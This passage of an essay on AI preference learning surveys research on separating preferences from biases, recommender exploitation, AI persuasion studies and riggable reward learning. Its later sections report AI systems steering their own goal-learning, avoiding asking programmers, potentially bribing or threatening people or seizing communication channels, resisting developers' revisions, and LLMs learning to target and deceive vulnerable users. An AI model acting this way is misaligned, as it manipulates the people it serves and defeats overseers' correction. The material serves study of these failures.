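Nobody knows how many assumptions an AI would need. In the optimistic scenario in Armstrong's *Learning human preferences*, a few are enough for an algorithm to grasp human theory of mind, divide a brain into plausible modules and isolate the preferences. Someone might tell it that anchoring is a bias and that people often overlook options they have never seen, and it would work out the rest. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so intertwined that the algorithm cannot separate them even with extensive examples.

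*What are biases, anyway?* points out that the word "bias" covers many different kinds of thing, including a feedback loop that changes a person's preferences. This variety is a reason for pessimism about teaching an AI to recognise biases. For example, racial prejudice looks more like a preference than anchoring does, so an AI that had learned to recognise anchoring might not recognise prejudice as a bias.

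Researchers could test this by giving an AI labels for some kinds of bias and checking its judgement on kinds it hasn't seen. The optimistic scenario would be favoured if the AI did well and different starting examples led to the same answers, and the pessimistic one if it needed new labels for every kind of bias. The chocolates are a small version of this test, where a good learner should be confident about the wheel and the taste but unsure about the rude seller. Such tests need cases on which people agree, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the AI would judge Mara's case correctly.

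An AI might need fewer labels if it compares what people do with what they approve of. Mara may take a biscuit at nine in the evening but approve a plan to keep the tin locked all next week. If her preferences are the same both times and only her weaknesses differ, then the difference between what she does and what she approves is due to bias. In the liking story, though, she approves the plan for the sake of appearances, so the AI would mistake her politeness for her preference.

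### Where the labels could come from

The most direct source is a list of known biases that researchers compile by hand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that such a list depends on the current state of psychology, and that an AI will draw wrong conclusions about people whose biases it omits.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) suggests that people may judge a move by what they think the agent can manage, a factor that existing models leave out. The decision rule that best fitted people's answers in the delivery-van game assumes instead that they compare each move with the best possible play. Suppose an agent can take a short path along a cliff or a longer path well away from it. Someone who thinks the agent is clumsy may prefer the long path, and an AI that assumed she was judging by perfect play could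 conclude that she dislikes cliffs.

Shah and his co-authors proposed in 2019 that an AI could learn people's biases from data. If it watches a person do tasks whose goals it already knows, it can learn from their mistakes how they plan, and then use that to infer what they want in other tasks. In experiments with simulated people, learning the planning process worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the kind of neural network used to represent it was so inexact that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

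The method also relies on a person making the same mistakes in both settings. If Mara played cards for points, the AI could learn that she forgets things and rarely plans more than two moves ahead, but not that she has a weakness for open tins. Someone would still have to supply the label "she wants the points". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that without limits on the kinds of error people can make, nothing ensures that the AI learns the right biases. They favour models in which people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort, which would make some errors much more likely than others.

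In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that if an AI understands human concepts well enough, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to take the research as roughly true. That instruction is short, but it brings in a huge number of assumptions, along with psychologists' disagreements about which choices are mistakes. The word "roughly" also leaves the AI to decide which findings to trust.

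Language models make this suggestion more practical than it was when Armstrong published it in 2021. They learn from a vast amount of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they can supply the usual labels without anyone extracting them from a brain. Researchers often test the models' theory of mind with stories about a character with a false belief, such as someone who looks for an object where she left it after another person has moved it.

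*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) argues that a person or animal could track what others believe, within limits, without representing their beliefs as beliefs. The same might be true of a language model, so its correct answers about what someone believes may not show that it represents beliefs as beliefs. Stories about false beliefs have a right answer because the storyteller decides what the character saw, but a test about Mara's wishes would have to score the model against what most people would say about her, and they might be wrong.

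### Inferring values from other values

Even good labels for the things Mara has dealt with would leave out many things she cares about. Most people would hate having a scorpion in their bedroom but have never had a chance to show it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an AI can infer such values from other values it already knows, because people want many things for the sake of something else.

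In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu, so its value to her is the difference she expects it to make. If flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccination reduces her risk from 20% to 5%, it is worth −5 − (−20) = 15. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from her injection that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It then couldn't infer that she wants to avoid flu, or that she would be glad if a colleague with flu stayed at home.

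The approach would help an AI make sensible guesses about new situations, including disasters that have never happened. It is less help in deciding between the stories about Mara. If the AI knows that she values her teeth and believes that sugar harms them, it can infer that giving up biscuits has some value for her. But this fits both stories, and the AI would still have to learn how much she values biscuits for themselves. The AI also needs a few correct values to start from, and has to assume that her other values follow from them fairly rationally.

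De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about values that depend on false beliefs. Someone might value smoking only because he thinks it is almost harmless. Labelling the belief and the value correctly would not determine whether the AI should help him smoke.

### Whether correct labels would reveal true preferences

If the AI had correct labels for every part of Mara's brain, it might find several things that deserve to be called preferences, because what people crave, enjoy and approve of can differ. For example, Mara might crave a biscuit, barely enjoy it and disapprove of having eaten it.

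*Learning (meta-)preferences* lists conflicts that don't fit a model of true preferences plus random noise. People put off tasks they would prefer to get on with. Some are prejudiced and wish they weren't. An addict may want to stay addicted, although he would have wanted never to start. Armstrong notes that an AI designed for an assistance game could legitimately treat either what such people do or what they say as their true preference, since its design favours neither.

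He suggests using a person's preferences about her own preferences to decide what counts as a bias. On this view, something is a bias only if she endorses calling it one at some level. Mara's craving would be a bias if she wished she didn't have it, and a preference if she was happy with it.

But people endorse exceptions to the rules they endorse. Most would agree that an option they don't take shouldn't affect their choice among the others. It would be odd to order apple pie over blueberry and then switch to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Yet a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy would have taken a smaller one if the largest had not been there, and she sees nothing wrong with that. An AI that enforced the rule would correct a choice she approves of.

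Some researchers doubt that there are stable preferences to find. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, joke that people have a stable preference between cake and death, but say that real decisions are much less clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a part of Mara's brain labelled "preferences" might be a process that produces one preference at breakfast and another in front of the tin.

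### Building preferences from fragments

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explains his own research agenda, which starts from preferences that are incomplete and sometimes contradictory. The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, a judgement that one outcome is better than another within a small mental model of the world. For example, someone going to the cinema might imagine the evening with and without a friend and prefer it with the friend. That model leaves out almost everything else in the universe, so the preference doesn't extend to every circumstance.

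Armstrong locates preferences in these models because both words and actions can misrepresent what we prefer. When we knowingly lie, he says, what we say differs from what we are modelling in our heads. If he is right, an AI that could read Mara's models could tell the two stories apart. In the liking story, she rates going on with biscuits as fine in her model at breakfast while saying the opposite. In the lapse story, she rates stopping as better. In her evening model she might still rate the biscuit as better, in which case she has two conflicting partial preferences. Or she might reach for the tin without any model, as a reflex, which Armstrong doesn't count as a value.

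The agenda then combines the fragments into a utility function, a single consistent ranking of outcomes with numbers attached. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, which Armstrong thinks resolves most conflicts because few preferences are exact opposites. Preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile, so he combines them in a way that keeps any of them from losing too much. The person's views about how to combine her preferences can override these defaults. Armstrong would rather give an overruled preference a very low weight than discard it completely. For Mara, the result might be a locked tin on weekdays and a biscuit on Sundays.

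This is messier than reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her preferences until they agree with one another and with her views about them. Armstrong worries that very simple preferences reach such agreement most easily, so aiming for it would discard much of what people care about. He still wants the final result to be consistent, because inconsistent preferences can lead people to lose things they value and get nothing in return, and can drift in directions nobody controls.

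Armstrong worries less about contradictions than about situations for which people have no preference yet. If an elected leader starts to act like a dictator, the case partly fits both tyranny, which people think they should resist, and ordinary democracy, which they think they should put up with. Nobody has considered exactly this case before, so nobody's mental models contain the answer. He concludes that we should avoid futures so strange that our moral categories break down.

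Some readers of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that an AI that copied a person's mental models would also copy her mistakes about engineering, and could do little better than she could. Armstrong replied with the example of a who-to-help preference, that one should help a drowning person if it is easy. This preference doesn't depend on knowing how to build a rescue device, so the AI could keep the goal and use its own engineering. This works for clear cases, but the AI also has to understand what counts as "help", and Armstrong accepts that such preferences become weaker as cases become less typical.

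The AI must also decide which models in a person's brain represent that person's own preferences. When Mara thinks about her sister, her brain contains a model of what her sister wants, and the AI mustn't mistake this for something Mara wants. The objector also expected neuroscientists to say they could not do any of this within ten years. Armstrong admitted that his appeal to neuroscience was closer to science fiction for now, but he hoped the definition would still help show when simpler methods fail, for example when people are likely to lie.

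The plan also depends heavily on parts that humans would design. In image recognition, researchers once designed the features for their programs by hand, but large networks that learned their own features worked better. Learned models of preferences could likewise work better than designed ones. But an AI trained only to predict people might describe them in terms of neurons or crowds, and values are easiest to see at a level between the two. The AI could ask people about cases where its candidate descriptions conflict, but their answers would be least reliable for the unfamiliar cases where it most needed them.

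### Whether there is an inner rational agent

According to *What are biases, anyway?*, the paper *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* defines a person's preferences as what she would choose if she knew everything relevant, could think without limit and had full self-control. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that such definitions assume, without good reason, that each person contains a rational agent whose consistent preferences would appear if psychological interference stopped.

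Complete information would correct Mara's beliefs about sugar, and unlimited thinking would let her work out every consequence of eating a biscuit, but she might still want different things when the tin is open and when it is locked. Self-control might make her wishes consistent, but only once someone has decided which wish should control the other. In the lapse story, self-control would mean leaving the biscuits alone, while in the liking story it might mean no longer giving in to the pressure to say she wants to stop.

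The objection is weaker against cases such as the wheel and the chocolate. We can call that effect a bias without believing in an inner agent, because hardly anyone would defend paying more because of a random number. The objection is also weaker against Armstrong's agenda, which is to build a consistent set of preferences from fragments without claiming that one already existed. But the result depends partly on the rules for combining the fragments. Two AIs with the same correct labels and different rules could serve Mara differently, and we couldn't tell from the labels that either was wrong.

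Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that, because preferences shift and depend on context, a general assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on, rather than try to match its user's preferences. Such an assistant could hide Mara's key if she asked it to in the morning, but it would need a standard for what to do when she asked for the key back that evening.

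## What an AI can exploit at each level

An AI that knows Mara leaves her biscuits alone when the tin is locked can help her by locking it. A biscuit company with the same knowledge could give away tins that don't lock. The company's task is easier. To sell more biscuits, it only needs to know what she will do, which it could learn from full black-box access. To serve her, the AI also needs labels to determine whether the liking story or the lapse story is true.

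### Knowing preferences, biases or the policy

Gorman and Armstrong separate three things an AI might know about a person. If it knows only Mara's preferences, such as her love of ginger, it can influence her by offering ginger biscuits. If it knows only her biases, such as a habit of eating whatever is open in front of her, it can get her to eat things she doesn't care for. If it knows her policy, it can predict how she would respond to any offer or trick and use whichever works best, even without knowing why.

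They then rank this knowledge by how dangerous it is in an AI with limited power and goals of its own, such as a recommendation system. Knowledge of preferences is the safest, knowledge of biases alone is the most dangerous, and knowledge of the policy is in between. They reason that an AI that knows only what Mara wants has to give her some of it in exchange for what it wants. An AI that knows only her biases has nothing to offer her and can only exploit those biases.

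The argument is reasonable for ordinary trade, but knowing someone's preferences isn't always harmless. A seller who knows the highest price Mara would pay for ginger biscuits can charge her almost that much, and a blackmailer has to know what she cares about.

Gorman and Armstrong are also concerned about an AI that its developers are still trying to align. They expect developers to try some normative assumptions, see what the AI does and revise the assumptions. An AI that learned to predict people before this process ended could use its predictions to stop the revisions, so the AI is safer if it learns a lot about preferences while it still knows little about the policy.

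### A simulated video recommender

To illustrate the ranking, Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 new videos to a user each day. The system succeeds if the user watches the video to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe the features of each video that matter to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five describe features that exploit their biases, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, five for what she enjoys and five for the tricks she is susceptible to.

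If Δ*R* is the distance between the video and the user on the preference features, and Δ*p* is the distance on the bias features, then

probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²).

The user's reward for watching a video is 10 − 100Δ*R*². A reward of zero represents whatever she would have done instead, so a video is worth her time only if Δ*R*² is below 0.1.

A system that lacks some of the user's numbers has to infer them from which videos she finishes and which she abandons. It generates 1,000 imaginary users, gives more weight to those who fit her record, and picks the video the weighted group would be most likely to finish. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

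| System | Videos watched to the end | Average reward to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises viewing, knows preferences and biases | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Maximises viewing, knows only preferences at first | In between, then rising | Smallest loss at first, then worsening toward −2.4 |
| Maximises viewing, knows only biases at first | The same as the row above | Largest loss at first, then improving toward −2.4 |
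| Maximises viewing, knows nothing at first | Under 40%, then rising | Between the two rows above, moving toward −2.4 |
| Picks the video that best fits the user's preferences | About 46% | About +3 |

The partly informed systems behave differently at first because each relies on what it already knows. The one that knows preferences begins with videos people like fairly well. As it learns their biases, it shows videos they like somewhat less so that it can use better tricks. The one that knows biases begins with the best tricks and adds more enjoyable videos as it learns what people like.

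For a viewing probability of 77%, the two squared distances must add up to about 0.26. The system has no reason to favour either kind of feature, so each is about 0.13. Watching such a video gives the user 10 − 13.1 = −3.1, and since she watches 77% of them, her average is about −2.4. The system that serves preferences gets much closer to what she likes, with a squared distance of roughly 0.035, but loses more than half of its viewings because it ignores the tricks.

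In a variant of the simulation, the system learns one of the user's ten numbers each time she rejects a video. It starts no better than the uninformed system, but soon overtakes both partly informed systems and approaches the fully informed one. Gorman and Armstrong use this variant to represent a system that can interpret its data. The ordinary system has a record of when each user stopped watching, but checks only whether she reached the end. A person with the same record might guess that she stopped where she liked the video least. Gorman and Armstrong worry that an AI could collect such records for a long time and then suddenly become able to interpret them, which would increase its influence without any new access. The simulation doesn't show how likely this is, because it gives the system the numbers directly.

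### Whether biases alone are the worst thing to know

The simulation illustrates the ranking but can't test it. The viewing formula treats preferences and biases identically, so the two partly informed systems get the same number of videos watched. Users' rewards differ only because the reward formula includes the distance from their preferences and leaves out their biases. Relabelling cliff-hangers as a preference and genre as a bias would reverse the ranking without changing anyone's viewing. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge this symmetry and the assumption that exploiting a bias is neutral in itself. They suggest that it can be harmful in real life, for instance because people dislike suspecting that someone is exploiting them. That would strengthen their ranking, but someone would still have to decide that enjoying a cliff-hanger is a bias.

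Even in the simulation, the ranking applies only to the early stages. Every system that maximises viewing ends up near −2.4, so the information it started with makes little difference to someone who uses it for years. By then it also doesn't need labels separating the user's preferences from her biases, because it would pick the same videos using only the probability that she finishes each one. Only the system that serves her needs to identify which five features are her preferences.

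The size of the harm depends on the value assigned to a perfect video, which is arbitrary. If that value were 20 instead of 10, the systems would choose the same videos, but the one that knows everything and maximises viewing would leave users at about +5, and the one that serves their preferences would leave them at about +8. Users would then be better off being exploited than having no recommender at all.

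An AI that knows someone's biases can also use that knowledge to help her. The system that serves preferences always picks the video the user would like most, even if she is unlikely to finish it. A system that maximised her expected reward would sometimes pick a slightly less suitable video with a cliff-hanger that keeps her watching. An AI that knows Mara can't resist an open tin can better help her stop, if that is what she wants. The harm in the simulation comes from combining this knowledge with a goal that isn't the user's.

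### Whether an AI can learn preferences alone

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This is difficult because preferences, biases and policy are closely connected. They express part of the connection using entropy, a measure of uncertainty written *H*:

*H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π).

The reward function and planner together contain more information than the policy, as in the information argument. A further assumption is that anyone who knew both the planner and the policy could deduce the reward function.

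Mara's planner and reward function together determine her policy, so an AI that already knows her planner can't learn her reward function without also learning her policy. An AI that knows only her reward function may not know when she will make mistakes, but it can still predict a good deal of her behavior. If it knows that she loves ginger, for example, it can expect her to buy ginger biscuits before it has ever seen her shop.

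The available evidence makes it even harder to learn what Mara wants without learning how she makes mistakes, or the reverse. Her choices and answers are part of her policy, and white-box access reveals the whole policy. Shah and his colleagues proposed learning how a person makes mistakes and then inferring what she wants, which is the order Gorman and Armstrong warn against.

An AI could still choose sources that reveal a lot about preferences and relatively little else. A page in which Mara carefully explains what she wants would be less useful to a manipulator than a year of footage from her kitchen. But to rely on that page, the AI would have to assume that she was honest and understood her own preferences.

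### Steering people with very little knowledge

Real systems can influence people with far less information about them than the simulated recommender acquires. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the chatbot had to promote books regardless of whether they suited the person.

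| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

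If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Chatting in itself made little difference, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Labels reduced that share only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

The chatbots relied heavily on making the other books look worse. Conversations in which they warned about the alternatives or described them flatly were the most likely to end with a sponsored book. Tailoring the description to what the person had said in the chat was more weakly associated with success. These are only correlations, since the chatbots selected when to use each technique.

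It is less clear whether anyone was worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar instead of their book, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. They take this as a sign that persuasion created genuine conviction. But people made this decision while still under the chatbot's influence, and the sponsored books may have suited them about as well as the others. After people learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, so a few evidently thought the steering mattered.

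Persuading people about politics doesn't seem to require knowing much about them either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy, typically lasting 14 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

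The AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI can flood anyone with claims, whatever their preferences and biases.

In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

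### Whether personal information adds to the effect

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), directly tested how much personal information helps a model persuade, in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. Some models received a person's initial opinion and her reasons for it. For others, the researchers added facts such as age, gender and party, and used all this information to train the model or to select the most promising replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion about 2.3 points more than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

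Other studies disagree about how much personalisation helps. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 beat human opponents in about two thirds of debates when it had demographic information about the person, but another study found only modest gains over a well-written generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one of two experiments, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict partly because experiments use personal information in different ways.

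These studies leave open whether knowing a person well would help an AI influence her. A few demographic facts reveal far less than her policy would, and even digital twins built from hundreds of answers captured little of how one person differs from another. Personalisation may add little because current models still know little about individuals. The simulated recommender suggests that better knowledge could help. Full knowledge of a user raised the share of videos watched from under 40% to 77%, though only under a formula that made the match between user and video all-important.

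Knowledge of people in general is enough to make an AI more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. A persuader could then generate at least 12 replies and send the one predicted to have the largest effect. With this method, a small model that could run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, as much as a far larger model. A campaign can succeed this way without knowing which people it will win over. An AI that serves Mara can't rely on averages in the same way, because she may not want what most people want.

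The predictive model didn't include an explanation of why a reply worked, and other experiments suggest that a manipulator doesn't need one. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) found, in a trial with 233 people, that an AI with a simple manipulative goal could be as effective as one that also had established psychological strategies. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant tried to damage a team's decisions. It did more damage when it used a model learned from data on people's behaviour than when it used a model of how they think. That comparison is tentative because it involved only 25 teams, but it fits the view that a manipulator can work from the policy alone.

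### Bodily signals and memory

Grey-box access might make an AI more persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets discuss their opinions with a chatbot that argued the opposite side. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil width, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. Even after learning about the sensing, one participant couldn't tell how the chatbot was using the signals.

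The effect may not have come from the signals. The chatbot received the data and the instructions together, and with them it asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which could have been more persuasive by themselves. Giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate would help test this. If it persuaded people just as well, its persuasiveness didn't depend on data from their own bodies.

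Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so they gradually learn more about each user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships on five days. Some models remembered the previous days, some had answers from a long questionnaire, and some had no personal information. Feelings of closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups, and personalisation didn't make people accept more of the model's impossible suggestions in a final task. People whose model had a memory did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and how much they told it about themselves grew faster. Both results come from exploratory analyses, so they need confirmation. If the disclosure result holds up, a memory would also help an assistant get people to reveal more about themselves.

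The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their policy conversations with AI models and human persuaders, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. But an assistant that talks to Mara every morning wouldn't need the effect of one conversation to last for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

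## When learning a person's preferences changes them

An assistant that talks to Mara every morning can influence her while it is still learning what she wants. If its goal depends on what it learns, it may get more reward by steering its learning toward a goal that is easy to satisfy. It could do this by choosing which of her answers to listen to, or by changing what she wants.

### Choosing when to ask

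Suppose the assistant will ask Mara once whether she wants to stop eating biscuits or continue, and will then pursue whichever goal she names. In the morning she says "stop" with probability 0.9. In the evening she says "continue" with probability 0.9. Helping someone give up a habit is hard and buying biscuits is easy, so the assistant earns 4 for serving "stop" and 10 for serving "continue". Its expected earnings are

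asking in the morning: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6,

asking in the evening: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4.

An assistant that maximises its expected reward will ask Mara in the evening. It doesn't have to lie to her, and she may be sincere whichever time it asks. But her answer sets the assistant's goal, so the assistant gains nothing by working out which answer is better evidence of what she wants.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this incentive with an AI that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It gives each goal a probability of one half, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It could ask its programmers, but it has worked out that they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and count each at half value, for a total of 1.5, so it avoids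 asking. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have tried to ask, even at some loss.

Armstrong suggests that a capable AI could get the answer it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or using ambiguous language and leading questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and answer its own question.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

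*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this kind of steering. It describes a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given the complete history of the AI's actions and observations. The AI's final goal is the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities.

A learning process is unriggable if nothing the AI does can change, on average, the goal it ends up with. Write *e*(*h*) for the averaged reward function after a complete history *h*. The process is unriggable if

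Σ P(*h* | plan) · *e*(*h*)

is the same for every plan the AI could follow, at every point along the way. Mara's assistant fails this test. If it asks in the morning, the sum is 0.9 *R*stop + 0.1 *R*continue. If it asks in the evening, the weights are the other way round.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the AI is only finding out about facts that its actions don't alter. Let μ stand for one way the world might be, including how Mara would answer at any hour. The process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(*R* | μ) such that

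P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over all the ways the world might be. The history then matters only as evidence about μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an AI cannot plan to shift its own average estimate of a fixed fact. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose Mara is equally likely to say "stop" or "continue" at either time of day. The process is now unriggable, since the two goals are equally likely whenever the AI asks. If her two answers always agree, it is also uninfluenceable, because either question reveals the same fact about her. But if her answers are independent, on some days she would say "stop" in the morning and "continue" in the evening. On those days, the goal the AI learns depends on when it asks and not only on a fixed fact about Mara, so the process is influenceable.

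An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, an AI is about to play chess and a coin toss decides its colour. Its goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can reverse that goal. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal that White wins, so the process is unriggable. The AI will reverse the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. In 2015, Armstrong proposed a stricter condition, that the AI's expected values must stay the same given any fact. The chess player violates this condition because, given that the coin lands heads, the reversal changes its goal from winning to losing. But Armstrong thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

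Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent that leads to the same best behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. That equivalent can be peculiar. When Mara's answers are independent, for example, it can assign the reward function 1.5 *R*stop − 0.5 *R*continue to a Mara who would say "stop" both times. The theorem doesn't show that unriggable learning is safe, because the facts the equivalent process learns about may have little to do with what anyone wants.

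### What a riggable learner gives up

Suppose that waiting until the evening lowers the assistant's reward by 3, whichever goal it ends up with. It expects 9.4 − 3 = 6.4 from waiting, which is still more than 4.6, so it waits. Yet waiting is worse whether Mara wants to stop or continue. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process would lead to one if the original reward functions were replaced with suitable ones.

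One test of this used a simulated child choosing a career on a small grid. Money lies one step away in one direction, with a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and a stethoscope lies one step away in the other, with a reward of 1 if medicine is. The child can walk to either parent and ask, and each move reduces its reward by 0.1. One version of the child adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and stays undecided if it asks neither. The other treats the mother's answer as correct, even if it doesn't ask her and has to predict what she would say.

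| What the parents would say | Child who adopts the first answer | Child tied to the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the child knows this | Walks to the mother, asks, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the child knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, really gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
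| Either answer from either parent, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: expects 5.2, really gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the child doesn't know which | Asks the father: 5.2 | Does the same: 5.2 |

In the first row, the child walks across the grid to hear something it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears it. In the second row, it refuses to hear something it already knows. Both would be odd behaviour in a learner trying to find the truth. The "real" rewards in the table assume that the mother is right, which was easy to stipulate in a game. For Mara, someone would have to decide whether to treat the morning answer or the evening one as right.

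### Training on users' ratings

Developers of language models have a commercial reason to train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up, as well as on the judgements of paid raters. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by using reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical use.

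The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the others.

This targeting makes the problem hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random check of 50 users has about a 36% chance of including none of them. A check that did include one would still find 49 acceptable conversations. Williams and Carroll mention two remedies that may seem promising, continued safety training and using another language model to filter out problematic answers. Filtering is difficult because the same answer can be fine for one user and harmful to another. For example, "Go on, have the biscuit" is friendly in the liking story but undermines Mara in the lapse story.

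Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can reward, but not how many real people are vulnerable or how much their preferences would change. In the evening question, Mara's assistant steers toward a goal that is easier to serve, whereas these models had a fixed goal of good ratings and influenced the people who gave them. In both cases, a person's response is supposed to guide the system, but the system can score higher by influencing that response.

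### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to tie the goal to something the AI can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the AI must maximise the reward that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If it must maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still write a note, but the note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there. They show that the same "counterfactual" construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

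Mara's assistant could aim at whatever she would have said on the Monday morning before she installed it. It could then expect no more than 4.6 no matter when it asked its questions, and an evening answer would be useful only as evidence of what she would have said that morning. A process tied to Monday evening would be equally uninfluenceable, but the assistant would usually end up buying biscuits. Choosing between the two means making a normative assumption about which of Mara's answers reflects what she wants. Someone other than the assistant must make that choice, or the assistant could use it to rig its learning.

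This remedy also requires the AI to estimate an answer Mara may never have given, so it needs to know a part of her policy it may never have observed. And if she sincerely changes her mind next year, the AI's goal won't change. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to correct.

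A second remedy adjusts the learned reward function so that its average is the same whether the assistant asks in the morning or the evening. If morning is the default, with an average of 0.9 *R*stop + 0.1 *R*continue, the assistant adds 0.8 *R*stop − 0.8 *R*continue to whatever it learns in the evening. If Mara says "continue" in the evening, the assistant's goal becomes 0.8 *R*stop + 0.2 *R*continue, so it mostly discounts her answer. If she says "stop", its goal becomes 1.8 *R*stop − 0.8 *R*continue, so it counts satisfying a wish to continue as a loss. This adjustment removes the incentive to rig the learning process, but it can give the assistant a goal that no version of Mara has.

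Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes a third remedy, compensating the AI when its goal changes. When the AI switches utility functions, it loses the amount it expects to gain under the new one and receives the amount it would have expected under the old one. For Mara's assistant, this cancels the advantage of 10 over 4, so it becomes indifferent to which answer it hears. It pursues its old goal before the switch as if nothing were going to change, then fully pursues the new one.

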